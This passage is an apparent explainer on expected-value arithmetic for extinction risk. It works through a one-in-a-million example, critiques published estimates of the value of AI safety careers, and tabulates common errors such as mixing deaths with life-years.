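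1. *Define the event.* The researcher's work adds one in a million to the probability that every human dies within ten years. This is a probability of extinction, not of an AI takeover or of "doom" in general.

2. *Count the living.* With 8 billion people, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths. At 40 remaining years each, that is 320,000 life-years.

3. *Count later births on Earth.* Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that low fertility limits them to 30 billion. There is a 39 percent chance that the population recovers but faces an extinction risk of 1 percent per century, which gives about 10¹² later lives. The remaining 1 percent goes to a future of a million years and 10¹⁴ lives. The average is

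 0.6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ + 0.39 × 10¹² + 0.01 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹²,

 so the work prevents about 1.4 million lives in expectation.

4. *Apply the moral weight.* An estimator with a 20 percent credence that these lives count in full, and 80 percent that they don't count at all, gets

 8,000 + 0.2 × 1.4 million ≈ 290,000.

 This combined figure depends on averaging over moral theories, so it belongs beside the separate totals and shouldn't replace them.

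5. *Keep space settlement separate.* A one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the Milky Way would add 10³³ expected lives to M and 10²⁷ to the expected harm. Adding this to the other totals would make every earlier step irrelevant, and the probability is little more than a guess.

6. *Compare with the benefits.* The work saves 10,000 people by other means. Its net effect is 2,000 lives saved if only the living count, and a loss of about 1.4 million if later births on Earth count in full.

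More than two-thirds of the average in step 3 comes from the 1 percent chance of a million-year future. Raising that chance to 5 percent, and lowering the 39 percent to 35, would increase the expected loss from 1.4 million to about 5.4 million lives. Readers need the range as well as the average, so the report could read:

We assume that this work adds one in a million to the chance that everyone dies within ten years, so we expect it to cause 8,000 deaths among people now alive, or 320,000 lost years of life. We also expect it to prevent between 30,000 and 100 million future lives on Earth, depending mainly on birth rates and on how long humanity would otherwise last. Our average is 1.4 million. We have left out space settlement, which could make the loss vastly larger. The work should save 10,000 lives in other ways, so it does more good than harm unless future people together matter more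 than 2 billion people alive today.

This takes six more sentences than reporting a single number, but a reader who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and recalculate the result.

### Published estimates for careers in AI safety

Estimates of how much good an AI safety researcher does use the same arithmetic, with Δp as the risk averted instead of the risk added. Hazem values one early-career researcher at $13.6 million in donations to effective charities, or 3,400 lives at the estimate's $4,000 per life. Dividing 3,400 by Hazem's multiplier of 90 billion people gives a risk reduction of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, or one twenty-fifth of a microdoom. If we counted only people alive today and assumed the catastrophe would kill all of them, the same career would save about 300 lives, worth $1.2 million.

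In this case, the risk estimate matters more than the choice between those two multipliers. Hazem assumed a 0.75 percent chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25 percent. Correcting that input alone multiplies the career's estimated value by about 33, while counting 90 billion people instead of only present deaths multiplies it by about 11. Hazem also assumed, without direct evidence, that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5 percent.

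An estimate in life-years shows the same pattern. In its cautious version, each researcher saves about 40 life-years per year of work, equivalent to one life. In its middle version, each saves a million life-years, or 25,000 lives. The stakes in the two versions differ by a factor of only six. Most of the gap comes from the assumed effect of the research, since the whole field cuts extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points in the cautious version and 2.5 in the middle one. The middle version also assumes a quarter as many researchers, working for a quarter as long.

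Hazem found only one earlier calculation of this kind, a table from 2022 that compares the career's value under different opinions about AI and the future. In all but the two most skeptical columns, the work is worthwhile even for someone certain that future people don't count. In the second most skeptical column, it is worthwhile only for someone who gives at least about 0.01 percent credence to theories that value happy future lives. This is a break-even calculation like the one above. The table is more useful than a single total because readers can find the column closest to their own beliefs.

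The table originally divided the whole field's effect by the number of researchers, as the life-year estimate does. A commenter objected that an additional researcher should do less good than the average one, because the most valuable work probably gets done first. Anyone who estimates the harm one person does this way should likewise ask how much the risk would fall if that person left.

The estimates can also have the wrong sign. A commenter on Hazem's post thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. In reply, Hazem suggested a model with a 90 percent chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. The average is then a cut of

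0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%.

If the two chances were equal, the average effect would be zero, and no multiplier could make the career valuable.

### Errors to look for

Most mistakes in these estimates come from combining a probability with a multiplier that doesn't match it. Checking the inputs usually reveals these mistakes, which are easy to miss in the final total.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
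|---|---|---|
| Mixing deaths with life-years | The total is about 40 times too large or too small, or a price per life sits beside a number of years | At $5,000 per life, 8,000 deaths correspond to $40 million. Treating 320,000 life-years as lives gives $1.6 billion. |
| Pairing a takeover probability with an extinction count | The source of Δp discusses takeover or "doom," but M includes everyone alive | If half of humanity survives a takeover on average, a one-in-a-million chance of takeover means 4,000 expected deaths, not 8,000. |
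| Applying the multiplier to harms but not benefits | Future people appear on only one side of the comparison | Work that adds one in a million to extinction risk and removes two in a million looks terrible if M is 10¹⁴ for the harm and 8 × 10⁹ for the benefit. With the same M on both sides, it is beneficial. |
| Using a possible population as an expected one | M equals the total for a single scenario, with no probability beside it | In step 5 of the full estimate, using 10³⁶ instead of 10³³ would overstate M a thousandfold. |
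| Calling lives never lived "deaths" | Expected deaths divided by Δp exceed the world population | Ten billion "deaths" from a one-in-a-million risk would require 10¹⁶ people to be alive. |

The last test is to divide the expected number of deaths by the probability, which works for any estimate that gives both. If the result is more than about 8 billion, the total includes people who would never have been born, and the estimator should list them separately so that readers can decide how much they count.
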